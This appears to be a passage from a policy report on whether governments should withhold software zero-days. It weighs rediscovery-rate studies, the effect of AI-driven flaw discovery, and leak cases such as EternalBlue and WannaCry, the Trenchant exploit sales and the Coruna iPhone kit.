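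BUSBY had bought nine of its exploits from outsiders. Two of these stopped working on current software when the makers rewrote the code, and the other seven became public after an average of less than a year and a half. Nine purchases are too few to prove much, but they are consistent with the worry about brokers. They also suggest that flaws bought under a non-disclosure agreement, which are the most likely to bypass the board, may be among the first to become public or stop working.

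In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) counted how often two parties had reported the same flaw to its maker. According to Naked Security, the first version, published in July, covered more than 4,300 flaws and put rediscovery at 15 to 20 per cent within a year. In that version, Herr and colleagues also suggested that flaws the US government was keeping secret might account for up to a third of all zero-days detected in use each year.

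Critics soon found a serious error. In the first version, 468 of 3,397 records for Google's Chrome browser counted as rediscoveries. CyberSecPolitics (2017), a security blog, found that most were duplicates created by Google's automated testing system. It estimated that only about 45, or 1.3 per cent of the records, were real rediscoveries. Herr and Schneier (2017), in *What You See Is What You Get*, admitted the mistake before the end of the month. They also withdrew the claim about government flaws, which they called a thought experiment at best.

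The corrected October 2017 version is the one to use. Herr and colleagues checked the Chrome duplicates by hand and counted a flaw as rediscovered only if two different parties had reported it. They included only flaws that the makers rated high or critical, except for OpenSSL, where they also included medium ones.

| Software | Period | Flaws | Found more than once | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
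| Chrome | 2009–2017 | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Android | 2015–2016 | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| Firefox | 2012–2016 | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| OpenSSL | 2014–2016 | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| All four | 2009–2017 | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

The corrected Chrome rate is still eight times the blog's estimate. One reason is that Herr and colleagues count cases where an outsider and Google's testing system found the same flaw, whereas CyberSecPolitics treated at least one overlap between a person and the system as a false positive. The broader count makes more sense for an agency keeping a flaw secret, since the agency can lose the use of that flaw even when the maker's own system finds it. But that count is less useful for estimating how often attackers find the same flaws.

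### Why the rates differ

The two teams studied different kinds of flaws. BUSBY's researchers chose theirs for use in operations. The flaws in *Taking Stock* came from popular open-source products whose makers mostly pay for reports, so many people were searching the same code for the same rewards. Easy flaws probably make up a larger share of that sample. Figures that Herr and colleagues obtained from Bugcrowd, a company that runs reward programmes, are consistent with this. More than one researcher had reported 16.9 per cent of the most severe flaws, compared with 28.1 per cent of those one grade lower.

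The teams also measured different events. Ablon and Bogart counted a flaw as found only when it became public. Clary (2017) points out in *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* that critics of secrecy worry more about a foreign agency that finds the flaw and keeps quiet, and the RAND data cannot capture such cases. He adds that the rate of public discovery could overstate the danger, because Russian or Chinese agencies may search quite different software than the NSA does.

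Herr and colleagues counted private reports to the maker, but their count stops when the patch comes out, because nobody has much reason to report a flaw after that. Some makers also fail to record duplicates. Two teams found Heartbleed within days of each other, but OpenSSL credited only one in its records. Criminals who find a flaw don't report it. These gaps make the measured rediscovery rate too low, though a few researchers raise it by reporting the same flaw under several names to collect extra rewards.

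Outsiders cannot check the RAND figures because BUSBY's data remain secret. The sample also leaves out 20 to 30 exploits that were too sensitive to share. Herr and colleagues published their data and scripts, which allowed others to find their mistake. For flaws that the NSA itself held, Herr and colleagues could offer only one rough comparison. Someone else had already found and used one of the five serious flaws (20 per cent) in one Shadow Brokers release, but nobody knows how typical those five were.

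RAND's figures are also inconsistent. If outsiders found a steady 5.7 per cent of flaws each year, an exploit would last about 17 years on average, far longer than RAND's estimate of 6.9 years. An average of 6.9 years implies a yearly risk of about 13.5 per cent, close to the rate in *Taking Stock*. Part of the gap probably arises because the 5.7 per cent is for the median year, which gives little weight to years when outsiders found many flaws. The yearly figure also seems to include exploits of uncertain status, which the lifetime estimate leaves out. Clary cites both figures as evidence that prompt disclosure brings little benefit, but the lifetime estimate supports him much less than the yearly rate does.

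### From a yearly rate to a stock of flaws

A small yearly risk grows over several years. Let *r* be the chance that someone else finds a flaw in a given year. The chance that nobody finds it that year is 1 − *r*, and the chance that nobody finds it for *t* years running is (1 − *r*)^*t*. The chance of rediscovery within *t* years is therefore:

1 − (1 − *r*)^*t*

At 5.7 per cent a year, the chance over five years is 1 − 0.943^5, or about 25 per cent. At 15 per cent a year, it is about 56 per cent. The 15 per cent rate is the bottom of the range in the July version of *Taking Stock* and is still well within the corrected range for individual products. The table applies both rates, and the corrected average of 12.7 per cent, to an agency that holds 50 flaws.

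| Time kept | At 5.7% a year | At 12.7% a year | At 15% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3 of 50 found | 6 of 50 | 8 of 50 |
| 5 years | 13 of 50 | 25 of 50 | 28 of 50 |
| 10 years | 22 of 50 | 37 of 50 | 40 of 50 |

Even at the lowest rate, the chance that others find at least one of the 50 flaws within the first year is about 95 per cent, if the discoveries are independent of one another. An official who approves each flaw separately, because its own risk is only one in 18, could easily overlook the combined risk.

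The formula assumes that *r* stays constant, which is doubtful. In Chrome and Android, more than 60 per cent of the rediscoveries came within a month of the first report. This is partly because the count stops when a flaw is patched, but easy flaws would also tend to be found first. The risk that someone else finds an old secret flaw could therefore be lower than the table suggests. Discoveries are not independent either. Researchers told Ablon and Bogart that when someone publishes a flaw, many others search the same part of the code, so an agency with several secret flaws there might lose them all at once.

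### Adding harm and intelligence value

A rediscovery rate alone cannot settle whether to keep a flaw. The agencies also need to estimate how likely the other finder is to be hostile, how much damage an attacker would do before a patch arrived, and how much the intelligence is worth. In its simplest form, keeping a flaw for another year makes sense if:

value of the intelligence > *r* × chance that the finder is hostile × harm

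For the router, suppose that the ministry's files are worth $10 million a year to the government, that an attack on the clinics and utilities would cost their owners $200 million, and that half of all finders are hostile. At a yearly rediscovery rate of 5.7 per cent, the expected harm is $5.7 million a year, so the government gains by keeping the flaw secret. At 15 per cent, the expected harm is $15 million a year, so disclosure is better. With these invented figures, the harm equals the value of the files at 10 per cent, which is between RAND's yearly rate and the rate implied by its estimate of lifetimes. The disagreement between the studies could therefore change the board's decision.

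The harm in the formula should include only what disclosure would prevent, since many owners never install patches. The intelligence value should include only what the NSA would lose by disclosing the flaw, after allowing for other sources and a replacement exploit. Replacing an exploit may be fairly quick. BUSBY's researchers took a median of 22 days to turn a suitable flaw into a working exploit, though finding the flaw usually took longer.

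Ablon and Bogart present the case for each side without choosing between them. If others rarely find the same flaws, disclosing one protects few people, and a government could reasonably keep it secret. But others do sometimes find them, so someone who thinks the possible damage is severe enough might accept secrecy only where rediscovery is practically impossible. This stricter view is close to the "nobody but us" test, if that test is applied honestly.

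### What AI does to the rediscovery rate

The 2017 studies describe a time when finding a serious flaw took skilled people weeks. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that finds and exploits software flaws with little human help. The twelve launch partners included Apple, Cisco, Google and Microsoft, whose products are used almost everywhere. According to *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense* (Mosk, 2026), Anthropic reported that the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws within a month.

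Mosk compared the Glasswing companies, which had access, with Chinese technology companies, which Anthropic's terms excluded. The Glasswing companies more than doubled their disclosures, publishing about 36 additional flaws per company each month, and took no longer than before to fix the flaws people reported. The chance that attackers were already exploiting a flaw when it became public fell by about 70 per cent relative to the Chinese companies. The number of exploited flaws did not change, but they made up a smaller share because the companies were publishing many more flaws that attackers had not yet found.

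Mosk acknowledges weaknesses in the comparison. Anthropic chose the companies, China has its own disclosure rules, and public records don't show whether users installed the patches. Still, the result matters to any agency with secret flaws in these products. Nobody has shown that rediscovery doubled along with disclosures, but if it did, *r* would rise from 5.7 to 11.4 per cent. An agency with 50 flaws would then lose about 23 of them in five years instead of 13. If *r* doubled from 15 to 30 per cent, it would lose about 42.

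Flaws in other companies' products may also be found sooner. Independent researchers had no access to Mythos, and Mosk found that those who had worked only on the Glasswing companies' code then reported 57 per cent fewer flaws in it and about two and a half times as many in other companies' products. A small router company's products might well get some of that extra attention.

#### Duplicate reports

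Open-source developers have more direct evidence of rediscovery. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (2026), a discussion on a security mailing list, one participant explained what happens when two people find the same flaw with the same tool. The project gets a duplicate report if the other person is a defender, but if it's an attacker, the attacks begin while the developers are still keeping the flaw secret.

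Greg KH (2026), who helps maintain the Linux kernel, wrote in the same discussion that separate groups were reporting the same kernel flaws within days, before the developers could merge a fix. Clemens Lang of the software company Red Hat had seen this too. Bagnall (2026), a developer of the file-sharing software Samba, estimated that people reported perhaps a third of Samba's valid security flaws more than once.

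The kernel project has since changed its rules. Tom's Hardware reports that the project's private security list used to get two or three reports a week and now gets five to ten a day. Linux creator Linus Torvalds concluded that AI-found bugs are "pretty much by definition not secret", and the project now asks people to send them straight to the relevant maintainers. According to the new documentation, quoted in Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds*, several researchers tend to find such bugs at the same time, "often on the same day".

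ROI AI (2026), which reports AI-found flaws, replied that it had seen little evidence of duplication and that a major project had marked none of ROI AI's dozen or so reports as duplicates. ROI AI has an interest in developers taking such reports seriously, and a dozen reports is a small sample compared with the experience of three large projects. But the developers' evidence is also informal. Bagnall's "maybe a third" is a guess about flaws that people chose to report, so it is not a sound yearly rate for the NSA's stock.

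#### Attacks so far

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), published on 30 September, found that AI is measurably changing how fast people find and exploit flaws and which types they find. However, The Next Web reports that VulnCheck, a company that tracks exploited flaws, called AI-assisted discovery "overhyped relative to the evidence available today" and logged 495 exploited flaws in the first half of 2026. According to CyberScoop, VulnCheck identified 1,061 flaws that people had found with AI in those six months, and attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3 per cent, about the same rate as for all flaws.

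VulnCheck's figures show that attackers do not favour flaws that defenders found with AI. They are weak evidence of what attackers find with AI themselves, because criminals and spies do not publish how they found a flaw. The figures also leave out most recent discoveries. Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* reports that only 126 of more than 23,000 Glasswing findings had led to entries in the public catalogue of flaws. The rest may include false alarms and flaws awaiting repair, and attackers with a similar model could be looking at the same code.

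### Do secrets expire sooner, or are there too many flaws to matter?

This evidence may mean that an agency now gains less by withholding a flaw. A higher *r* shortens the time the agency can expect to use the flaw and raises the expected harm for every year it waits. The NSA would get less intelligence from the router, and the clinics would face a greater risk. Withholding might still be useful for short operations. An exploit-development team told Ablon and Bogart that its customers were happy if an exploit stayed secret for at least 12 months, and even with an *r* of 30 per cent a year, seven in ten would last that long. The case for keeping a flaw secret for five years or more is much weaker.

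The opposite view is that disclosing one flaw hardly matters because software contains so many. HackerOne's *The New Era of AI Vulnerability Discovery* says that patching one flaw in a product with 6,000 is "noise". HackerOne, which runs programmes that reward people for reporting flaws, points to an early 2026 test on Firefox, a browser that experts had examined for decades. In two weeks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scanned about 6,000 files and produced 112 separate bug reports, and Mozilla confirmed 22 vulnerabilities. If attackers can easily find another way in, disclosing the flaw would mean the NSA gave up its access to the ministry without making the clinics much safer.

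Experts disagreed about whether software flaws are plentiful or scarce long before AI. Ablon and Bogart cite Schneier, who thinks they are plentiful, and another security expert, Dan Geer, who thought they were scarce enough for the US government to buy all those on the market. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023), a study of Chromium (the open-source base of Chrome) and Firefox, found that discovering and patching flaws makes it harder for attackers to find more. Mosk's results are less clear. Doubling the number of disclosures did not reduce the number of exploited flaws, which is what one would expect if flaws were plentiful, but the data cover only a few months.

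The duplicate reports could occur even if flaws are plentiful, because the teams use the same models and ask similar questions, so they find the same flaws first. If a program had 6,000 equally hidden flaws and two teams each found 100 at random, they would have only one or two in common. The Linux and Samba developers see far more overlap than that, but there could still be a small group of flaws that everyone now finds within days and a much larger group that current models miss.

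If flaws are plentiful, an agency can easily find another and loses little by disclosing the one it has, so their abundance is a weak argument for secrecy. Ablon and Bogart suggest that an agency needs only a few spare flaws for any one product and could report the other similar ones to the maker. A flaw that someone has already found and turned into an exploit is also a more immediate danger than one that nobody has noticed.

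AI creates one new difficulty for disclosure. Bagnall warns that models make it easier to work out an exploit from a patch or an announcement, so everyone who uses the software needs to install the fix at about the same time. A patch could therefore put small clinics that never update their routers at greater risk for a while.

The added risk from AI to a particular secret depends on whether current models can find the flaw. An agency could test this by running publicly available models on the product. If the models find the flaw, others have probably found it too. If they don't, the agency learns only that the secret may be safe until the next model comes out, which could be months before the board's yearly review.

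## How a withheld flaw escaped: EternalBlue and later leaks

Attackers can steal an agency's exploit for a flaw it is keeping secret, buy the exploit from an insider or copy it from an attack that used it. This saves them the work of finding the flaw and learning how to use it. The most damaging known case is EternalBlue, an NSA exploit for Microsoft Windows.

### The NSA's use of EternalBlue

The flaw was in the part of Windows that lets computers on a network share files and printers. An attacker could make a computer run any program by sending it specially crafted messages. The attacker did not need a password, and nobody had to open an attachment or click a link. A spy with access to one computer in an office could therefore reach the others, and a criminal could build the flaw into a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine.

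Most of what the public knows about the NSA's use of EternalBlue comes from one Washington Post report of May 2017, which relied on unnamed officials and former employees. According to IBTimes UK's *Did the NSA know it was hacked?*, which summarises the report, the NSA used the tool for five years, and a former official called the intelligence it produced "unreal". A former employee said that a target that spotted the tool might copy it and use it to break into systems across the Defense Department. Some officials discussed whether the flaw was so dangerous that they should tell Microsoft, according to a passage of the report quoted in Techdirt's *NSA Was Concerned About Power Of Windows Exploit* (2017).

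These people spoke after the exploit had caused a disaster, when they had good reason to remember their doubts. But they also praised the tool, which makes it less likely that they were simply distancing themselves from it.

If the five-year figure is right, the NSA began using EternalBlue in about 2012, while the VEP was dormant. Nobody has said publicly whether the board looked at the flaw after the White House revived the process in 2014. With no periodic review, the NSA's original decision to withhold the flaw could have stood for all five years.

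### From the first leak to the patch

The Shadow Brokers appeared in August 2016, when they published samples of their collection, including the firewall exploits, and offered the rest to the highest bidder. Some officials suspected a leaker like Snowden, and others thought Russia had hacked the NSA's headquarters. Fortune (2016) reported that by late September the leaders of the FBI's investigation had discounted both explanations. Nobody has publicly established who the Shadow Brokers were or how they got the tools.

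The NSA learned that the Shadow Brokers had EternalBlue and warned Microsoft, on a date that is not public. Microsoft postponed its February 2017 security updates, and on 14 March it released a patch for every version of Windows that it still supported. Citing the Post's report, Goodin writes in *Fearing Shadow Brokers Leak NSA Reported Critical Flaw To Microsoft* that NSA officials did not tell the outside world how severe the flaw was. A hospital's computer staff could see that Microsoft rated the update as critical, but not that thieves had a working exploit and might publish it.

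The Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue on 14 April, along with other Windows exploits and DoublePulsar, a backdoor that lets an attacker load further programs onto a computer after breaking in.

### WannaCry and NotPetya

Four weeks later, on Friday 12 May, a worm called WannaCry began using EternalBlue to spread. It encrypted the files on each computer it reached and demanded a ransom to unlock them. It affected more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries, according to *Investigation* (2017), a report by the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog. SC Magazine gives a figure of more than 300,000.

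Britain's National Health Service (NHS) was among the worst affected, though the attackers had not singled it out. WannaCry disrupted 81 of the 236 trusts that run hospitals and other services in England, as Tripwire reports from the audit. It also infected 603 other NHS organisations, including 595 family doctors' practices. Doctors and hospitals cancelled about 19,500 appointments, and five hospitals had to send ambulances elsewhere, according to Hern (2017). On the first evening, a security researcher limited the damage by activating a "kill switch" in the worm's code, which stopped it from locking more computers.

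NotPetya followed on 27 June, starting in Ukraine and spreading to multinational companies through their offices there. It looked like ransomware, but its victims had no real way to recover their files. Axios' *China-linked group used NSA hacking tools before they leaked* (2019) puts the damage from WannaCry and NotPetya at billions of dollars each.

### Who could have stopped it

Two days after WannaCry began, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, blamed government agencies for "stockpiling" flaws and failing to protect them. He compared this to thieves taking some of the US military's Tomahawk missiles (Fortune, 2017). His criticism also covered the CIA, whose hacking tools had leaked that spring.

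The comparison with a stolen missile fits the loss of control, but it is misleading about what the owner can do afterward. Copying an exploit, unlike stealing a missile, leaves the original in place, so the theft may go unnoticed for months. But while the owner can't disarm a stolen missile from a distance, a patch makes every copy of an exploit useless against the computers that have installed it. Once the NSA knew of the theft, it could still prevent much of the harm, provided that it warned Microsoft early enough.

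It is hard to judge whether the NSA warned Microsoft promptly. About seven months passed between the Shadow Brokers' first release and the patch, and Techdirt argues that the NSA turned to the equities process only when it realised it could not keep the flaw secret. The delay may have been innocent, since the first samples attacked firewalls and did not show that the group also had Windows tools. A more cautious agency would have assumed in August that the thieves had everything stored with those samples. If the NSA had warned Microsoft then, and Microsoft had taken a month or two to write the patch, computer owners would have had about seven months to install it before WannaCry.

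They had 59 days to install the patch, and many did not. NHS Digital, which ran the health service's national computer systems, sent out critical alerts about it in March and April. Infosecurity Magazine's *NHS and Government to Blame for WannaCry, Says NAO* reports that the government had written to trusts in 2014 about the need to replace old systems such as Windows XP. The National Audit Office found that the Department of Health had received a warning about cyber attacks on the NHS a year before WannaCry but did not formally respond in writing until July 2017. In a statement reproduced in ICO's *NHS cyber attack*, the head of the audit office, Amyas Morse, concluded that the NHS could have prevented the attack by "following basic IT security best practice".

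Morse's conclusion and Smith's are compatible. The NHS could have protected itself by installing the patch, and the NSA could have made the stolen exploit much less useful by reporting the flaw years earlier. But the NHS's failure was less surprising. Hospitals run scanners and other equipment that they can't easily update, and after every release some computer owners are slow to patch. An agency deciding whether to withhold a flaw should expect such delays. If it plans to warn the maker only after a theft, it is relying on millions of owners to patch within weeks.

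### What earlier disclosure could have prevented

If the NSA had told Microsoft about the flaw in 2012, computers sold over the next five years would have come with the patch or received it in their first updates, and most owners of older machines would have had time to install it. Windows XP would have received it too, because Microsoft supported XP until April 2014. That support had ended by March 2017, and Microsoft released an emergency XP patch to the general public only on 13 May, after WannaCry had struck. But most of the computers WannaCry infected ran the newer Windows 7, so the extra years for patching would have mattered more than XP support. The Shadow Brokers could still have published EternalBlue, but a worm built on it would have infected far fewer computers.

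Earlier disclosure would not have protected owners who never install patches. It might have exposed some of them sooner, because attackers can learn about a flaw from its patch. Reporting this one flaw would not have fixed the others in the Shadow Brokers' collection. NotPetya also spread by collecting passwords from the computers it infected and using them to log in to others, so one unpatched machine could be enough to bring down a network of patched ones.

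The government would also have lost up to five years of intelligence. Unnamed NSA officials defended the agency's work with EternalBlue as necessary for gathering foreign intelligence, SC Magazine reports. The former official's word "unreal" suggests the loss would have been large. Nobody outside government can compare that loss with the damage, because the operations are still secret. Even so, the officials' defence supports using the flaw in 2012 much more strongly than it supports saying nothing after August 2016, when the NSA knew that someone had taken at least some of its tools.

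Theft also changes the calculation for a single flaw. Let *s* be the chance that an exploit leaks to attackers in a given year, and *r*, as before, the yearly chance of rediscovery. If a leak always leads to an attack, keeping the flaw for another year makes sense only if:

value of the intelligence > (*r* × chance that the finder is hostile + *s*) × harm

For the invented router, the expected harm at RAND's yearly rate was $5.7 million, and the files were worth $10 million. An attack would cost $200 million, so a yearly leak risk of 2.15 per cent, or one leak in about 47 years, adds $4.3 million to the expected harm and removes the advantage of secrecy. The NSA has had one known leak of this size in the 16 years since the 2010 policy, which would suggest a rate of about 6 per cent. A single event is a poor basis for a rate, but it gives no reason to treat the risk as zero.

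A leak can also expose an agency's whole stock of flaws, whereas other researchers usually rediscover flaws one at a time, or a few at a time in the same part of a program. A thief who gets into an agency's store of 50 exploits may take all of them in one night, and the software makers would then have to repair all the flaws at once.

### Copying an exploit from an attack

The former employee feared that a target might turn an NSA exploit against others, and this had probably already happened with a related tool. In May 2019 the security company Symantec reported that a group it calls Buckeye had been using NSA tools since at least 31 March 2016, more than four months before the Shadow Brokers appeared. Symantec's *Buckeye* calls the tools' makers the Equation Group, the security industry's name for the NSA's hackers, and does not name a country. Other researchers have linked Buckeye to China's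 Ministry of State Security, according to SecurityWeek's *Chinese Hackers Used NSA Tool a Year Before Shadow Brokers Leak*.

Buckeye used a version of DoublePulsar, the backdoor that the Shadow Brokers published a year later. To install it, the group built its own exploit tool, which combined two Windows flaws that Microsoft did not know about. Two of the NSA's leaked exploits, EternalRomance and EternalSynergy, used one of these flaws, which Microsoft patched in March 2017 along with the flaw behind EternalBlue. The other flaw does not appear in the leaked NSA tools. Microsoft patched it in March 2019, after Symantec found it.

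The main evidence about how Buckeye got the tools comes from differences between its tools and the leaked ones. Its DoublePulsar worked on newer versions of Windows than the leaked one and had an extra layer of disguise, which the original developers may have added. Buckeye also never used FuzzBunch, the program that the NSA's hackers used to manage their tools, which suggests that it had only a few pieces of the collection. Symantec concludes that Buckeye may have recorded an NSA attack as it crossed a network and rebuilt the tools from the recording. The company considers two other explanations less well supported: that Buckeye found the tools on a poorly protected NSA server, or that an insider leaked them.

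The router example shows how such copying could work. To break into the ministry, the NSA has to send the long string of characters to the ministry's login page. If the ministry's technicians record incoming traffic, they may find the string afterwards. They could then use it to break into a clinic in Ohio, even if they never work out which check is missing. A Windows exploit is far harder to reconstruct, but the NSA still has to send a copy to the target whenever it uses one, however well it guards its own copy.

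Symantec saw Buckeye use the exploit tool against organisations in Hong Kong, Belgium, Luxembourg, the Philippines and Vietnam, but saw no targets in the United States. Eric Chien, a director at Symantec, told CBS News that the company had never seen a case like this and that he was surprised nobody had noticed for two years. The NSA may have noticed and kept quiet. If it did not notice, the case is a warning that officials might not know if someone else were using a flaw they had withheld, which is one of the things they consider before withholding one.

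The attacks continued after Buckeye seemed to disappear in mid-2017. Symantec found the exploit tool in use until at least September 2018. The newest sample dated from 23 March 2019, so whoever had the tool was still working on it eleven days after Microsoft had patched the second flaw.

### The executive who sold exploits to a Russian broker

Agencies also buy exploits from companies, whose employees can steal them. L3 Trenchant, a subsidiary of the US defence contractor L3Harris, develops hacking tools for the intelligence agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. One of the firms that merged to form it made the tool the FBI used on the San Bernardino iPhone. In October 2025 Trenchant's former general manager, Peter Williams, pleaded guilty to stealing its trade secrets.

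Williams admitted taking eight exploit components over three years and selling them to a Russian broker for cryptocurrency, according to the Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*. Trenchant had meant to sell them only to the US government and selected allies. The broker, Operation Zero, advertises that it supplies the Russian government. His contracts with the broker were worth up to $4 million, of which he received about $1.3 million. In February 2026 a judge sentenced him to 87 months in prison.

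Trenchant kept its code on a network with no internet connection, which should have stopped an outside hacker, but Williams had full access to that network. When FBI agents asked him in July 2025 how a thief might have got the code out, he suggested that an insider could have copied it onto a phone or an external drive. He later admitted doing this himself. Zetter Zero Day's *The Sad Decline of Trenchant Exec Who Had Everything* also describes how he escaped suspicion. After the FBI warned Trenchant in October 2024 that a foreign broker had some of its code, the company started an inquiry and had Williams oversee it. Trenchant fired one of his subordinates, and Williams went on to sell another tool for $500,000.

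According to Zetter Zero Day, Williams discovered that a South Korean broker was using stolen code he had sold to Operation Zero, and then sold the Russians at least one more tool. The US Treasury sanctioned Operation Zero, which it said had sold the stolen tools to "at least one unauthorized user", MeriTalk reports.

The guilty plea establishes the thefts and the sales, but nobody has publicly shown who used the tools or against whom. Prosecutors said the tools could have given Russia access to millions of devices. Williams's lawyer replied that they were unclassified commercial products and that Williams had chosen those he thought least likely to cause harm. He also said prosecutors had no evidence that Williams knew the tools would reach the Russian government, which is hard to accept as an excuse given how the broker advertised itself.

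The financial loss is also uncertain. Prosecutors asked for $35 million in restitution, based on Williams's own estimate of what only two of the tools were worth. The court ordered him to pay $10 million, according to Zetter Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold Zero Days to Russian Buyer Ordered to Pay*. Both figures cover the loss to Trenchant and L3Harris, not any harm to people whose devices the tools could break into.

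Prosecutors have never said which software the tools attack, so outsiders can't check whether anyone warned its makers after the theft, as the NSA eventually warned Microsoft. The VEP might not have required a warning, since flaws bought under a non-disclosure agreement can bypass the board.

### The Coruna iPhone kit

In March 2026 Google's researchers described a set of iPhone exploits that had passed through several hands within a year. The kit, which its developers apparently called Coruna, contains 23 exploits that form five complete chains. Each chain takes over a phone when its owner opens a web page. The chains cover versions of the iPhone's software released from September 2019 to December 2023.

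Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) traces three users during 2025:

- In February, a customer of a commercial surveillance company used parts of the kit against selected targets.
- In the summer, a suspected Russian espionage group hid the kit on Ukrainian websites and attacked selected visitors.
- By the end of the year, criminals operating from China had put it on a large number of fake finance and cryptocurrency sites, where it attacked any vulnerable iPhone.

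The criminals added a program that searches the phone for bank details and for the recovery phrases that unlock cryptocurrency wallets. The sequence of users is well established because Google recovered the kit's code and could follow it from one user to the next. Google says it is unclear how the kit passed between them, but thinks its movement points to an active market in second-hand exploits.

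Good evidence also links the kit to an earlier spying campaign. In 2023 the Russian security company Kaspersky discovered that someone had broken into iPhones on its own office network, in a campaign it named Operation Triangulation. Kaspersky compared the code after Google's report, and its *Coruna* concludes that one of the kit's exploits is an updated version of one used in Triangulation. Four others share the same underlying code, and the developers wrote two of these after Kaspersky had exposed the campaign. The shared code suggests that the original developers, or someone with their source code, kept improving the same product. Another team could have written its own exploits for the Triangulation flaws, since their details had long been public, but this is less likely.

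The identity of those developers can only be inferred. According to TechRadar's *iPhones targeted by 'new and powerful' malware*, the phone security company iVerify thinks the kit may have started as a US government framework because of its complexity and the sources of its exploits. Google found that the developers had written extensive notes in native English, which would fit an American, British or Australian origin, or a private company with customers in several countries. Neither Google nor Kaspersky names a government or a company as the developer. The Trenchant case can't settle the question either, because prosecutors have not identified the tools Williams sold.

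If iVerify is right, Coruna repeats much of what happened with EternalBlue, including the role of slow patching. Google first saw Coruna exploit a flaw that Apple had fixed in January 2024, more than a year earlier. The kit does not work against the latest iPhone software, so the victims in 2025 were people with older software. An exploit can therefore remain useful to criminals long after it stops being useful to a spy agency whose targets keep their phones up to date.

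Criminals were still using Coruna in November 2026. *An Instagram ad was all it took* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes attacks with Coruna and a newer kit, DarkSword. A version of DarkSword appeared on a public code-sharing site within a week of researchers disclosing the kit. One DarkSword attack began when an Instagram advertisement loaded while the phone's owner was scrolling. Researchers have not reported how many phones these attacks infected.

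One criminal operation delivers the kits through advertisements. *MoldyRoost* (Roshan and Stein, 2026) linked more than 480 advertising domains to the operation between May and November 2026, with targets in over 47 countries. When someone taps one of the advertisements, a program checks which software version the iPhone runs and chooses a suitable kit, using Coruna for older versions. The operators also record which advertising channel brought in each victim whose wallet they empty.

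## Why an agency with both missions may keep what it learns

The NSA's decision to keep EternalBlue secret doesn't imply that anyone there was indifferent to hospitals. Officials can weigh each case honestly and still lean towards secrecy because of what they see at work, who wrote the case file and who is absent from the meeting. The evidence is much better for some of these pressures than for others.

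### Where the pressure comes from

An agency sees what it gains by keeping a flaw secret but seldom sees what other people lose. If NSA analysts use a router flaw to read a foreign ministry's files, their reports may reach the White House. If they disclose the flaw so that it can be fixed, they may prevent an attack on a clinic in Ohio, but nobody will know to credit them. In 2013 the President's Review Group, a panel that Obama appointed after the Snowden leaks, wrote that senior managers notice new intelligence, while steady defensive work offers "fewer opportunities for dramatic success".

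Michael Morell, one of the panel's five members, had been deputy director of the CIA, so at least one insider held this view. But it was a judgement, and no published data show that the NSA rewards staff who exploit flaws more than staff who get them fixed. EternalBlue fits the description, since the NSA got the intelligence and a health service in another country suffered much of the later damage.

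The agency that finds a flaw also writes the first account of it. Under the U.S. Government charter, that agency recommends an outcome before any other agency has seen the case. If the flaw were in a router, Commerce would then have only a week to respond to analysts who might have studied the router for months. The government doesn't publish how often the board follows the finder's recommendation, so we can only guess whether the other agencies usually defer to it.

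The best indirect evidence is Healey's estimate that the government kept far fewer flaws secret once the NSA no longer decided alone. But the change came soon after the Snowden leaks, when the NSA had other reasons to be cautious.

Classification prevents the router's maker, which knows the product best, and the clinics, which have the most to lose, from objecting. Neither has a seat on the board or hears about the case. It is harder to show that this changes decisions, since officials from Commerce or Homeland Security may argue the owners' side well. At a minimum, the board has to judge how far the faulty code has spread without asking the company that wrote it.

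The President's Review Group explained why secrecy and civilian defence now conflict so sharply. When only the army used a vulnerable system, commanders could secretly order their own staff to protect it. An agency that wants to protect millions of civilian router owners has to give up the secret, because a warning that reaches them will also reach foreign spies.

The least-supported claim is that agencies that exploit flaws outvote those that defend against them. By Healey's count, the agencies that exploit flaws lack a majority, and the government has not published any votes.

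The imbalance may matter more before the vote, because the NSA's hackers and its defenders share the Department of Defense's single seat. In 2016 the defensive side had about 3,000 people and the spying side about eight times as many, according to a Washington Post report quoted in emptywheel's *NSA Reorganizing in Manner that Directly Conflicts with President's Review Group Recommendation* (2016). Outsiders don't know how the NSA settles its internal disagreements, and the larger group need not always win. But if the defenders lost the argument inside the NSA, they would have no seat of their own where they could make it again.

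### The advice to split the NSA

The President's Review Group wanted to change both the agency and how the government decides whether to disclose zero-days. It concluded that "in almost all instances", fixing flaws in widely used code serves the national interest better than using them to spy. It also wanted the National Economic Council to take part in the reviews alongside State, Commerce, Energy and Homeland Security, but the 2017 charter gave the council no permanent seat.

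The panel's more radical proposal was to move the NSA's defensive arm, the Information Assurance Directorate, into a separate agency within the Department of Defense. The new agency would report to the department's cyber policy officials instead of through intelligence channels. The panel would have preferred to put the directorate in the Department of Homeland Security, but it expected Congress to resist moving it out of the defence budget.

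The panel gave three main reasons for separating the NSA's defensive work from its offensive work. Staff who had found a way into a system might be reluctant to see a patch block it, defenders got less attention from management, and companies no longer trusted the NSA to take defence seriously. The panel accepted that people who break into systems and people who protect them learn from each other, but it thought they could keep working together after a split.

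Obama accepted the panel's advice on zero-days but kept the defenders inside the NSA. Before the panel delivered its final report, the White House also rejected a related proposal to stop putting one officer in charge of both the NSA and Cyber Command.

In February 2016 the NSA did roughly the opposite of what the panel had advised. It announced that it would combine the operational parts of its spying and defensive directorates in a single Directorate of Operations. Fortune (2016) quotes Admiral Michael Rogers, the director, complaining that the agency had built "walls of granite" between the two. Adam Schiff, then the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, argued that the line between collecting intelligence and protecting information had almost disappeared in computer networks, because a flaw that needed patching at home was often a chance to collect intelligence abroad.

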